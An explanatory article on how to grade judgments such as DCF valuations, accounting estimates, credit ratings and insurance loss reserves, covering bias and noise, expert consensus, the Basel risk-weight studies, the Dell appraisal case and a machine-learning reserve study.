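# Scoring AI judgments in accounting estimates, credit ratings and valuation

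## How a precise figure can rest on a contested judgment

Accountants, credit analysts and valuers often have to put a number or a grade on something nobody can observe, such as the loans a bank will not get back, the chance that a company will fail to repay its bonds, or the worth of a business that is not for sale. Although the results look like measurements, they depend on assumptions that competent people disagree about. This makes it hard to tell whether a given answer was good, and it is no easier when an AI system produced the answer.

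A discounted cash flow valuation (DCF) has this problem in a form small enough to work through by hand. The method forecasts the cash that an asset will pay its owner and reduces each payment to its value today, since money that arrives later, and might not arrive at all, is worth less than money in hand. The yearly rate of reduction is the discount rate. Take an asset that will pay 100 a year from now, with the payment growing 2% a year for ever. At a discount rate of 8%, next year's payment is worth 100/1.08 today, the following one 102/1.08², and so on without end. The series adds up to the first payment divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate:

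100 / (0.08 − 0.02) = 1,667

At a discount rate of 9.5% the same asset is worth less:

100 / (0.095 − 0.02) = 1,333

A point and a half on the rate removes a fifth of the value, and the arithmetic is correct both times.

Two competent analysts can choose discount rates for the same company that differ by 1.5 percentage points. The usual discount rate for a company is the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which averages the returns that lenders and shareholders require, in proportion to the money each group has put in. Suppose a quarter of the money is debt that costs 5% after tax, a rate that follows from the loan contract and the tax code. No contract sets the return that shareholders require, so the analyst has to infer it, typically from past stock market returns and from how sharply the company's shares move with the market. The result depends on which years and comparable companies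 the analyst uses. An analyst who estimates 9% for the shareholders gets a WACC of 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8%, while a colleague who estimates 11% gets 9.5%. Both can defend their number, and professional analysts who value the same company do disagree about this rate.

### Facts, calculations and assumptions

The 1,667 rests partly on facts that a contract or a ledger settles: the interest rate on the debt, the tax rate and the cash the asset paid last year. Anyone can redo the calculation. If an analyst wrote 1,250 beside a discount rate of 9.5%, a reader with a calculator could find the mistake in a minute (1,250 is the value at 10%). The growth rate and the return that shareholders require are assumptions, and no document settles either on the day of the valuation.

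Actual growth can be compared with the assumed growth each year, but confirming the assumption is slow because, at 8%, payments more than ten years away make up 56% of the asset's value. The return that shareholders require can never be observed.

Assumptions can still be criticised without knowing the future. Growth of 7% for ever would lift the value at a discount rate of 8% to 10,000, but a company that kept it up would eventually outgrow any economy growing more slowly. For less extreme assumptions, a grader can check whether a rate falls inside the practice range, meaning the spread of values that professionals actually use for that quantity. But the grader cannot work out the assumptions from the final figure alone, because a discount rate of 9% with growth of 3% also gives 1,667. If the grader has only a reference answer (the answer a judgment is compared with, often one expert's work)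 of 1,667, an analyst who disagrees with the expert on both assumptions can get full marks, while one who disagrees only on the discount rate, using 7%, is 20% out.

Accounting rules make a similar distinction. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that companies follow in much of the world outside the United States. Its *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* defines an error in past accounts as an omission or misstatement that arises from failing to use, or misusing, reliable information. The information must have been available when the company approved the accounts, and the company must reasonably have been able to obtain it. Errors include mathematical mistakes, misread facts and fraud. The board states that a change of estimate that results from new information or more experience is not the correction of an error.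 Suppose a manufacturer sets aside 5 million for warranty repairs and ends up paying 8 million. The treatment of the 3 million shortfall depends on what information was available when the company approved the accounts. If a report on the defective part was already on file and nobody used it, the company made an error and has to correct the old accounts as though the error had never happened. If the defect came to light afterwards, the extra 3 million goes into the current and later years and the old figure stands.

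A pension liability reported to the nearest thousand can depend on somebody's view of which corporate bonds are "high quality". Accounting rules require a company to discount its pension promises at the market yield on such bonds, but do not specify which bonds qualify. Past practice was to use bonds with one of the two highest credit ratings. After the financial crisis fewer bonds had those ratings, and somebody asked the committee that interprets the standards whether lower-rated bonds would do. In a 2013 decision that the IASB reprints with the standard, the committee replied that the concept of high quality should not change over time. It also said that choosing the bonds typically requires judgment, which may often have a significant effect on the accounts, and it declined to write further guidance.

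### Estimates, ratings and valuations

The IASB defines an accounting estimate as a monetary amount in financial statements that is subject to measurement uncertainty, meaning that the company has to estimate it because nobody can observe it directly. The board's examples include allowances for loan losses, warranty provisions, the depreciation of equipment and the fair value of an asset. The board says reasonable estimates are an essential part of preparing accounts and do not undermine reliability, but it warns that judgments become more subjective as the number of assumptions behind them rises.

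A credit rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will pay. S&P Global Ratings, one of the large agencies that sell these opinions, describes its ratings as forward-looking and concerned with relative creditworthiness, so a rating places one borrower above or below another. The scale usually uses letter grades, such as AAA down to D (S&P Global Ratings, *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials*, 2024). A rating can apply to a borrower as a whole or to one particular debt.

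A valuation is an estimate of what an asset or business is worth, and a discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis is one way to reach it. A valuation becomes an accounting estimate once a company puts it in its accounts. Where an identical asset trades in an active market, the quoted price gives the value and little judgment is needed.

Companies already use AI for this work, but sources differ on how deeply. In BDO's *Beyond adoption* (2026), a survey of 200 finance leaders, 99% said that their organisation uses AI to generate or inform at least one estimate or judgment that its outside auditor reviews. A company would meet that description even if AI had only informed a single estimate. The areas named include valuations and impairment assessments, which test whether an asset is still worth its recorded value. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which summarises what the firm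 hears from chief accounting officers, reports that AI remains largely restricted from the core preparation of financial statements because of worries about governance and auditability. The two accounts are compatible if AI mostly supplies a forecast or draft that a person then carries into the books. Both firms sell audit and advisory services and have an interest in the subject. In banking, Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft in which banks expect AI to make important credit and risk decisions autonomously, though this describes their plans rather than their current practice.

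There is much less evidence on whether the AI's judgments are any good. In KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), 64% of 1,013 senior finance leaders reported better forecast accuracy over the past year. They were describing their own departments, and only 29% of the organisations formally track where AI adoption fails. The reasoning is not always available to inspect either. Just 49% of the leaders BDO polled said they could explain and substantiate all their AI-assisted outputs. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, in which 26% of audit partners named poor documentation of AI models, assumptions and decision logic among the main control problems at their largest client.

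### Four ways to grade a judgment

Facts and calculations need no special method, because one can look up the facts and redo the calculations. People have used four kinds of evidence to assess assumptions and any figure that contains them, and each kind suits a different question.

Comparing a judgment with those of experts shows whether other competent people would have reached the same answer from the same facts. The grader gives several experts the same file and sees where the judgment being scored falls within the range of their answers. The grader can do this immediately, even for quantities that no later event will reveal, such as the return shareholders require. But a whole profession can share a bias, so agreement is poor evidence that a judgment is correct. With only one expert, the comparison measures little more than resemblance to that person's view.

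A judgment can be compared with what later happened, such as the claims an insurer paid, a default or a sale price. This is the obvious way to catch an error that all the experts share. It takes time, and it requires many cases because luck affects each one. If a lender puts the chance of default on a loan at 2% and the borrower defaults, the 2% may still have been right. Some outcomes are also never observed. For example, a bank that turns down an applicant does not find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

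A third kind of evidence comes from official corrections. A company may issue a restatement, which is a formal correction of accounts it has already published, or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may publish its findings in an enforcement release. This evidence shows whether a responsible body later concluded that the figure was wrong when the company issued it. Because accounting rules distinguish errors from forecasts that turn out wrong, corrections should catch bad facts, bad arithmetic and ignored information far more often than bad forecasts. The warranty provision that fell 3 million short because of an unforeseeable defect would not lead to a restatement. The absence of a correction may also mean that nobody checked the figure.

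Inspecting the reasoning means asking whether the person had adequate grounds at the time. An inspector checks where the inputs came from, whether the assumptions fit together and how much the answer changes when one assumption changes. Company accounts contain some of this information, since the IASB requires companies to disclose the assumptions that carry a significant risk of a material adjustment within the next year. Its examples of suitable disclosure include the sensitivity of a figure to its assumptions and the range of reasonably possible outcomes. An inspector can assess a single case without waiting for the outcome. But a well-written rationale can accompany a bad number, and inspectors, like other experts, can disagree.

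Hindsight can spoil any of these if the grader knows the outcome. The IASB acknowledges this problem in its rules, which don't require a company to restate an earlier period if doing so would take significant estimates and nobody can objectively separate what was knowable then from what emerged later.

### The basic measures

Suppose four appraisers value the same house at 99, 99, 107 and 107 (in thousands), and it sells for 100. Their errors are −1, −1, +7 and +7. The mean absolute error averages these errors ignoring their signs, which gives (1 + 1 + 7 + 7)/4 = 4, so the appraisals missed by 4,000 on average.

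The mean squared error averages the squares, which makes large misses count for more: (1 + 1 + 49 + 49)/4 = 25. Its attraction is that it splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, here +3, since the appraisals average 103. Noise is the scatter of the appraisals around their own average, measured as a standard deviation, and here each lies 4 away from 103. So 25 = 3² + 4². The two parts call for different evidence. One can calculate the noise on the day the appraisals come in, from the appraisals alone, while the bias stays unknown until the house sells. A comparison of experts can therefore measure how much they scatter and is blind to any error they have in common. Averaging the four has the same limit: it removes their scatter and leaves the full bias of 3. (When the errors come from many different houses, the noise term also picks up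 the luck in each sale price, and a grader should not put all of it down to the appraisers.)

When the judgment is a category, the natural measure is how often two people agree, but this overstates their consistency when one category is common. Suppose two auditors each sort 100 loans and each marks 10 as impaired, meaning unlikely to be repaid in full, with 5 loans on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100 loans. Two people who each marked 10% of loans at random would agree on 82 on average (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, divides the auditors' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is probably a fairer figure than 90%, since each auditor missed half of the loans the other marked. Basic kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad,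 which suits a yes-or-no question better than a rating scale, where a difference of one step matters less than a difference of six.

Probabilities need two further measures, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a bank gives each of 1,000 loans a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default. Discrimination is the ability to rank riskier cases above safer ones, whatever the stated probabilities. A bank can have either without the other. If it gives every loan a 2% chance of default and 2% of them do default, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and its estimates do not help it decide whom to lend to. If it gives one group of loans a 20% chance and another 40%, when the true rates are 1% and 3%, it ranks the groups correctly but would set aside far too much money for losses.

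Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on what the judgment is for. A loan-loss allowance is an amount of money, so the level has to be right. A credit rating is an opinion about relative risk, so the natural first test is discrimination, which credit analysts often summarize in a single number, the accuracy ratio. S&P Global publishes how often borrowers in each of its rating categories later defaulted. If the default rate rises steadily from the top grade to the bottom, the ranking works. But these rates cannot show whether the ratings were calibrated unless someone first assigns a default probability to each grade.

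## Underwriters, auditors, banks and court experts given the same facts

Comparing experts also shows how much a judgment depends on who makes it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made such a comparison at a large insurance company. The company wrote realistic cases like those its underwriters, the staff who set premiums, priced every day. About 50 underwriters read a case and each put a dollar figure on it. Kahneman described the set-up in a 2018 interview, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), and said the cases involved insuring financial firms against fraud.

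Kahneman calls this a noise audit. The participants work separately, and the gap between two randomly chosen underwriters is the difference between their premiums divided by the average of the two. If one asks for 7,250 and the other for 12,750, the difference is 5,500, the average is 10,000 and the gap is 55%.

The company's executives expected a gap of about 10%. The median gap was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide payouts, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. When the three put the same question to 828 executives in various industries, the median guess was again 10%. Kahneman gave different figures in the 2018 interview, 50% for underwriters and 58% for claims adjusters. The claims adjusters' figure is therefore less certain than the underwriters', but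 both sources put the gaps far above what the executives expected.

If the premiums for a file follow a bell curve, a median gap of 55% implies a standard deviation of about 58% of the average premium. Mean squared error equals bias² plus noise², so an individual premium was typically wrong by at least that much, even if the average premium was exactly right. This assumes that each file had one right price, which seems fair because the underwriters worked for one company and any of them could have handled a given customer.

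The cost is much less certain. The book quotes a senior executive's estimate that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Kahneman told the economist Steve Levitt that the total was probably over a billion. Nobody knew the right premiums, so both figures are guesses. These accounts also don't name the insurer, which makes the audit hard for an outsider to check. Other organisations have produced similar results. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, that when analysts at an investment firm valued one company from identical data, any two valuations differed by 44% on average.

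Nobody at the insurer had noticed that its underwriters disagreed when given the same facts. In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman says that an underwriter never learns whether a premium was right, yet grows more confident over the years. He thinks people become sure of themselves when they start agreeing with their own earlier decisions.

### What kind of disagreement it is

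Two underwriters can disagree in ways that call for different remedies. Suppose Ann prices a bakery at 8 and a bank at 12 (in thousands), while Ben prices them at 12 and 16. Ben is always 4 higher, which Kahneman and colleagues call level noise. Now suppose Ann says 8 and 16 while Ben says 12 and 12. Their averages are equal, yet they disagree about both customers, and this is pattern noise. The two add up as squares, in the formula that *Precision in the Face of Noise* takes from the book:

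system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise includes occasion noise, the differences between one person's answers to the same case on different days. A grader needs several cases per person to separate level noise from pattern noise, and the same person has to see a case twice without recognising it to isolate occasion noise. A manager can remove level noise by telling Ben to subtract 4 from every answer, but no such adjustment works for pattern noise. According to the book, as Econlib notes in a review, pattern noise is the larger part in many systems.

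Averaging reduces all of this noise, though Kahneman overstated the effect in the 2018 interview when he said that 12 underwriters would eliminate it. Averaging *n* independent judgments divides the noise by the square root of *n*, so 12 underwriters would cut 58% to about 17%. But if the underwriters' errors correlate at 0.5, because they learned the job from the same people, an average of 12 is no more accurate than an average of two whose errors are uncorrelated.

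### Agreement among auditors as a stand-in for accuracy

Auditors' judgments are even harder to check than underwriters'. When an auditor concludes that a company's payroll controls are strong, usually no later event shows whether the auditor was right. Researchers studying the quality of such judgments therefore measured how closely auditors agreed with each other.

Robert Ashton's 1974 experiment was the model for much of this work. Ashton gave 63 practising auditors short descriptions of payroll systems. Each description answered the same six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the people who prepared the payroll were separate from those who paid it out. The auditors rated the strength of the controls on a six-point scale, and the correlation between any two auditors' ratings averaged about 0.70. Later studies repeated the design with other audit tasks, and treating high consensus as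 a sign of expertise became common.

One objection is that correlation ignores the level of the ratings. If one auditor rates three companies 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the first would distrust all three payroll systems and the second would rely on at least two. Researchers were dissatisfied with the available measures for years, and *Consensus and accuracy in accounting studies of decision-making* (Keasey and Watson, 1989) was still proposing a new one.

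The more serious objection is to inferring accuracy from consensus. In a large panel whose members correlate with one another at 0.70 on average, their average correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of 0.70, which is 0.84. But consensus doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because auditors who all rely on the same irrelevant detail can agree completely and have a correlation of zero with the truth. Their accuracy reaches the maximum only if their errors are independent, so anyone who infers accuracy from consensus is assuming independence.

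Auditors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because auditors study the same standards, take their firm's training and often start from last year's file. A panel with such shared influences can go far wrong. Suppose two panels of five specialists estimate how much a bank will lose on its property loans, and the bank eventually loses 10 million. Panel A's members all take their default rates from one database, which covers only years of rising property prices, while each member of Panel B uses a different source.

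| | Estimates (millions) | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 | −4 | 0.14 | 16.02 |
| Panel B | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 0 | 2.83 | 8 |

The members of Panel A differ from one another by at most 7%, well inside the 10% that executives find tolerable, so a noise audit would rate them highly. Yet their mean squared error is twice that of Panel B, which would do very badly in the same audit. The problem gets worse if a grader uses Panel A's average of 6 million as the reference answer, because a junior analyst or a piece of software that answered 10 million would then be scored as 67% too high.

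To test whether consensus can stand in for accuracy, researchers need a task with a known answer. In *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, Davis and colleagues (2000) chose a task that auditors do rather badly, estimating how often errors occur. They examined whether consensus and accuracy went together and whether experience affected the relation. The choice was sensible because shared mistakes are most dangerous in tasks that people find hard. But researchers can't run this test on the judgments that led them to use consensus, because those judgments have no known answer.

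A more recent audit has the same limit. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) analyses expert ratings of scientific papers and concludes that "the problem is noise, not bias". The specific biases it examined, such as those connected with the gender and affiliations of authors and experts, were small compared with the differences between individual judges. The conclusion is fair for those factors, and the paper adds that bias may still be present. But scientific papers have no true score, so the audit could not detect a bias that all the experts share.

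People may also agree because one has seen the other's judgment. Kahneman told Levitt about a university where one reader graded an applicant's essay and passed it to a colleague with the grade on the front page. A visiting psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back, where the second reader wouldn't see it. The staff replied that they used to do that but had stopped because there was too much disagreement. Something similar happens in meetings when the boss speaks first.

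Structured discussion doesn't reliably bring experts' judgments closer together either. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* describes seven experts who judged the disease risks of releasing captive birds into the wild. Their best guesses differed by 94% to 151% on average, depending on the disease. After the experts discussed their answers and gave new ones, noise rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. The discussion may still have improved the answers, but the spread alone isn't enough to tell.

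### Banks that rank borrowers alike and disagree about the level

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The two main inputs are the probability that a borrower defaults within a year and the share of the loan that the bank would lose if that happened. Regulators' formulas use these to calculate risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans adjusted for risk. The capital ratio is the bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank that estimates lower risk reports a higher ratio with the same capital, so it has a reason to underestimate risk.

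In *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, examined how much the estimates depend on which bank makes them. Data from more than 100 major banks showed large differences in average risk weights. The committee attributed most of these to differences in what the banks owned, since a bank with riskier loans should have higher risk weights. To examine the remaining differences, it collected 32 major international banks' estimates for the same governments, banks and companies.

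The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but differed on the level of risk, both in the probability of default and in the loss after a default. The committee calculated that these differences could move the capital ratio of some outlying banks by as much as 2 percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks fell within a narrower range. A bank with 10 billion of capital reports a ratio of 12% if its risk-weighted assets are 83 billion and 8% if they are 125 billion, which is 50% more for what could be the same set of loans.

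In the terms of the previous chapter, the banks agreed on discrimination but not on calibration, and a study that measured only correlation, as Ashton's did, would have missed the disagreement. Estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. One likely reason, which the committee mentions, is that governments rarely default, so banks have little data to learn from. A bank with 100 borrowers, each with a 0.1% chance of default per year, has a 61% chance of seeing no defaults in five years. If the true risk is three times as high, the chance is still 22%, so the bank could not tell from five years without a default which of the two figures to use.

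Supervisors used the results to find outliers and press for more consistency. But an outlier only differs from its peers, and the most cautious bank in the group may be the one that is right. If all 32 banks set their estimates low to save capital, the middle of the group would fall too, and none would be an outlier.

The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covers 35 banks and extends the analysis to retail and small-business lending. European Union supervisors make a related comparison every year, but they compare banks' estimates for their own loans, which mixes differences in judgment with real differences between customers. The European Banking Authority's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (EBA, 2026) finds that default probabilities have converged for some kinds of loan. For companies, the range covering nearly all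 the banks narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, while the spread among the middle half of the banks stayed about the same. Estimates of loss after default show no clear trend.

The EBA suggests that the convergence may be due to regulators, who have spent a decade making banks' methods more alike. If so, it is weak evidence that the estimates have improved, because banks that follow the same guidelines will also share any errors in those guidelines. The EBA therefore compared the estimates with the default rates that each bank had experienced over ten years. Banks with higher default rates reported higher probabilities of default on average. But banks with quite different default rates often reported similar probabilities, and banks with similar default rates reported different ones. The EBA says that underlying risk alone does not appear to justify the extent of these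 mismatches.

National supervisors also judged whether each bank's departures from the benchmark were justified. They considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios they found 10–13% unjustifiably low, and they rarely found more than 5% unjustifiably high. We would expect this pattern if banks chose low estimates to reduce the capital they must hold, but supervisors may have looked harder for underestimates because the law requires them to act on those in particular.

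Some of the disagreement is legitimate. Banks estimate default probabilities twice, once for regulators and once for their accounts, and the EBA compared the two. For one large group of company loans, the median bank's accounting figure was 81% of its regulatory figure, yet at about a quarter of banks it was the higher of the two. Neither has to be a mistake. The regulatory figure should stay stable through good years and bad and includes a margin of caution, whereas the accounting figure should respond to current economic conditions. A grader who put both in one pool would record noise between two correct answers to different questions. (Split credit ratings, where two agencies grade one borrower differently, raise the same difficulty.)

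Noise doesn't require randomness. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* points out that two judges who each apply a fixed rule with perfect consistency will still produce noise if their rules differ. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the institution wanted a single rule, as the insurer clearly did. A noise audit therefore has to begin with an agreed purpose as well as the same file for everyone.

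### Dell and the experts on each side

In October 2013 Michael Dell and a private equity firm bought out the other shareholders of the computer maker Dell for $13.75 a share. The company was incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets shareholders who think a buyout price is too low ask a court to appraise their shares and award them the "fair value". Some shareholders did so, and their expert valued the shares at $28.61 each, while the company's expert valued them at $12.68.

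By the insurer's measure that is a gap of 77%, even though the company is one of the best documented in the world. But each side chose and paid its own expert, which can produce a wide gap even if every expert is honest. Suppose honest valuations follow a bell curve. Two experts picked at random will differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. If each side instead consults five experts and hires the one whose figure suits it best, the average gap is 2.3 standard deviations, even though no expert has changed their opinion. The gap would be wider still if the experts also adjusted their figures to favor the side that hired them.

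Opposing experts are therefore a poor sample for estimating either the noise in a profession or the right answer. Averaging works when errors are independent, but here each side's lawyers had selected for errors in its favor. The midpoint of the two Dell valuations is $20.65, about 50% above the deal price. A court known for splitting the difference would also encourage exaggeration, since every extra $2 in an expert's figure would add $1 to the award.

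The trial judge in the Court of Chancery carried out a separate discounted cash flow analysis and relied on it exclusively, rather than splitting the difference, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Dell Inc. v. Magnetar Global Event Driven Master Fund Ltd., et al* (2017) recounts. The result was $17.62, about 28% above the deal price. The judge was neutral and careful, but this third figure rested on the same kind of assumptions about growth and discount rates as the other two.

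On December 14, 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision and sent the case back. It held that the trial court was wrong to give the deal price no weight, because on the facts the trial court itself had found, the price deserved "heavy, if not dispositive, weight" (quoted in Kelly, Murphy and Stirling, 2018). Stout's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dell Appraisal Ruling* notes that the court also found that Dell's stock price had substantial value as evidence.

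The Supreme Court trusted the price because of how the sale had gone. The merger agreement gave Dell a "go-shop" period, during which it could look for a better offer. Potter Anderson's *Dell, Inc. v. Magnetar Glob. Event Driven Master Fund Ltd* (2017) reports that interested parties could inspect the company in depth and had access to its founder, and that two rival bidders made proposals. Those proposals showed that a form of the winner's curse had not scared off every rival. Michael Dell knew the company better than any outsider, so an outsider who outbid him might have reason to think the price was too high. If that worry had kept everyone away, the lack of a higher offer would have been weak evidence that the price was fair.

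The case for market evidence is that many investors and bidders judge a company's value separately and lose their own money if they overpay. A pair of hired experts lacks these safeguards, and an expert witness who is off by $10 a share loses nothing directly. The law still allows appraisals because a market price can be biased, since bidders work largely from information the company gives them and a founder who is buying wants a low price.

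The Delaware Supreme Court declined to adopt a presumption in favour of the deal price, both in this case and in an earlier 2017 case about the lender DFC Global, where it also reversed the appraisal. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Significance of Deal Price in Appraisal Cases* says this leaves some confusion about what the default is. The refusal makes sense if the weight a deal price deserves depends on the circumstances of the sale. When a controlling owner buys out a private company and no one else can bid, the court has no real market evidence and must rely on the experts and their cash flow forecasts.

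The company's expert put the value at $12.68, within 8% of the $13.75 deal price, while the shareholders' expert was more than 100% above it. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Stresses Value Of Deal Price In Appraisal Case* remarks that a value that seemed much too high probably did not help the shareholders. However, the two experts should not be scored by their distance from the deal price, because it was public before either of them testified. The company's expert could see how close $12.68 was to it, so that closeness is little evidence of how well the expert would value a company that nobody had yet bought.

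## Insurance reserves, warranties and loan losses that are later settled in cash

Estimates of insurance claims are easier to grade than estimates of the fair value of a Dell share in 2013, which no later event revealed. The insurer eventually pays the claims, and the total then stops depending on anyone's opinion, though this can take years. Someone hurt in a car crash in December may not file a claim until the spring and may need treatment long after that, but the insurer still has to estimate the cost of the crash in its December accounts. The part it expects to pay but hasn't yet paid is the loss reserve. Reserves make up about two-thirds of the liabilities of an average property and casualty insurer (the kind that covers cars, buildings and workplace injuries), according to *Machine learning improves accounting estimates* (Ding, Lev and colleagues, *Review of Accounting Studies*, 2020).

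### Ten estimates of the same claims

American insurers must repeatedly re-estimate the cost of each year's claims in Schedule P, a part of the annual report that they file with state regulators. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which those regulators coordinate, writes the instructions, and NAIC's *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025) contains a recent revision. The insurer assigns each claim to the year of the event that triggered the cover. It estimates the total cost of that year's claims at the end of the year and again at the end of each of the next nine years. It also reports what it has paid so far. Six lines of business showed only two years of this history until a change to ten that NAIC (2024) recommended.

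The histories are undiscounted, and the reserves include expected inflation. An estimate of 10 million is therefore a forecast of 10 million in cash payments, and a grader can compare it with the actual payments without having to settle on a discount rate.

Ding and colleagues reproduce the filing of one insurer, National Lloyds. These are its figures for the claims of 2005, in thousands of dollars:

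| End of year | Estimated total | Paid so far | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 24,097 | 15,867 | 8,230 |
| 2006 | 20,611 | 19,078 | 1,533 |
| 2007 | 23,627 | 20,352 | 3,275 |
| 2008 | 24,554 | 21,584 | 2,970 |

After one year, the first estimate looked 3,486 too high, or 14% of the estimate. After three years, it looked 457 too low, or 2%. A grader who stopped in 2006 would have marked the managers down for an estimate that turned out to be fairly accurate. The revised figure was too low, since payments alone had exceeded it by the end of 2008.

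Those percentages also understate the error, because the company had already paid two-thirds of the first estimate and only the remaining 8,230 was a forecast. As a share of the forecast, the apparent error was 42% in 2006 and 6% in 2008.

How long a grader has to wait depends on the type of insurance. Ding and colleagues calculate that homeowners' insurers pay 73% of the eventual total in the year of the event. Workers' compensation insurers, which cover injuries at work, pay 25% in that year and have paid only 93% after five more years.

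Insurers also have some control over when they pay claims. Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Claim Payment Delays?*, find that insurers delay payments after adverse events, and that those with less capital or liquidity do so more. A one-year delay has little effect on a ten-year total, but it would distort a grade based on the first year or two of payments. It would also make a troubled insurer's claims look cheap when a regulator most wants to know what they will cost.

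### A statistical model against the managers

Ding and colleagues used these filings to test whether a statistical model could estimate claims better than the insurers' managers had. Their data run from 1996 to 2017 and contain 32,939 observations, each covering one insurer's claims in one line of insurance for one year. The five lines are personal car liability, commercial car liability, workers' compensation, commercial multi-peril (a package policy for businesses) and homeowners'. The outcome is the amount the insurer had paid after ten years, so the latest claims date from 2008.

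The researchers used a random forest for four of the lines and a linear regression for homeowners' insurance. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the observations into groups by criteria such as whether premiums exceed a certain amount, then predicts the average cost within each group. The inputs were facts available at the end of the year in question, such as premiums, payments to date and the number of open claims, along with economic data for the state. The researchers built one version from these inputs alone and another that also used the managers' own estimate.

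They first tested the models by cross-validation, shuffling the observations into five groups, training on four, predicting the fifth and repeating until every group had been predicted. For workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2007, the managers' mean absolute error was 13,214 (again in thousands of dollars). The model's was 7,298, or 6,861 when it could use the managers' estimates. In homeowners' insurance the managers did better, with an error of 3,962 against 5,548 for the model. Ding and colleagues point out that homeowners' insurers know most of the year's cost by December. Their managers can also tell hurricane damage from a guest's broken leg, while the public filings combine the two.

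In a harder test, the model trained on all claims up to a given year and predicted the next year's. The table shows the model's mean absolute error relative to the managers' when the model did not use their estimates as an input. A minus sign means the model was more accurate.

| Line | Cross-validation, 1996–2007 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal car liability | −18% | −10% | −11% | −20% |
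| Commercial car liability | −18% | −4% | −7% | −24% |
| Workers' compensation | −45% | −59% | −58% | −27% |
| Commercial multi-peril | −18% | −26% | −16% | +26% |
| Homeowners' | +40% | +76% | +48% | +43% |

The model was more accurate in 11 of the 15 later tests. Adding the managers' estimate reduced its error in 13 of them, so the managers evidently had useful information that the filings did not contain.

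Ding and colleagues report all 15 differences as statistically significant, but their standard errors are too small to be right. For commercial car insurance in 2008, they give an average gain of 998 with a standard error of 5.7. Their error figures imply that, across the 592 insurers, the size of the errors had a standard deviation of about 18,900 for the managers and about 9,100 for the model. The difference between the two must then have a standard deviation of at least 9,800, and dividing that by the square root of 592 gives a standard error of at least 400. The researchers resampled their data 10,000 times to measure the uncertainty, and the published standard errors look like the correct ones divided by 100, the square root of 10,000. If so, none of the six gains in car insurance reaches two standard errors. The gains in workers' compensation in all three years and the managers' lead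 in homeowners' insurance still do.

The workers' compensation result has a different weakness. To predict the claims of 2006, the researchers trained the model on the claims of 1996 to 2005 and their ten-year costs. But at the end of 2006, only the claims of 1996 and 1997 had a complete ten-year record, and the record for the 2005 claims wasn't complete until the end of 2014. The inputs contained no future information, as Ding and colleagues say, but most of the outcomes used in training did. This is a form of look-ahead bias, in which information from after the forecast date inflates a forecaster's accuracy. With language models, the outcome itself may be in the training text.

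Suppose the cost of workplace injuries fell across the country in 2004 and 2005. A model trained on the final bills would reflect the whole fall, while a manager at the end of 2006 would have seen only the start of it. The model's advantage should be largest where claims take longest to settle, and workers' compensation is the slowest of the five lines. How much of the 59% would remain if the test were rerun using only the payments known at the time is hard to say. Some of it probably would, since the managers' estimates in this line had a large and persistent error, averaging 16% too high over the whole period.

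Bertomeu (2020) adds in *Machine learning improves accounting*, a published discussion of the study, that cross-validation can overstate a model's accuracy when the same companies appear in the training and test groups. The model can then learn quirks of a particular insurer or year that happen to recur in the test. Testing on later years removes only some of this problem.

The sample also contains only insurers that were still in business in 2017, because the researchers needed ten years of payments. It therefore leaves out insurers that set their reserves far too low and went bankrupt. Those were the most expensive mistakes, and omitting them makes managers as a group look more cautious than they were.

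### Errors that cost more in one direction

Bertomeu mainly objects that a smaller average error is not necessarily an improvement. Mean absolute error gives the same weight to an estimate that is 5 million too high as to one that is 5 million too low, but an insurer that reserves too little may be unable to pay its policyholders, so managers who deliberately overestimate reserves may be prudent rather than inaccurate.

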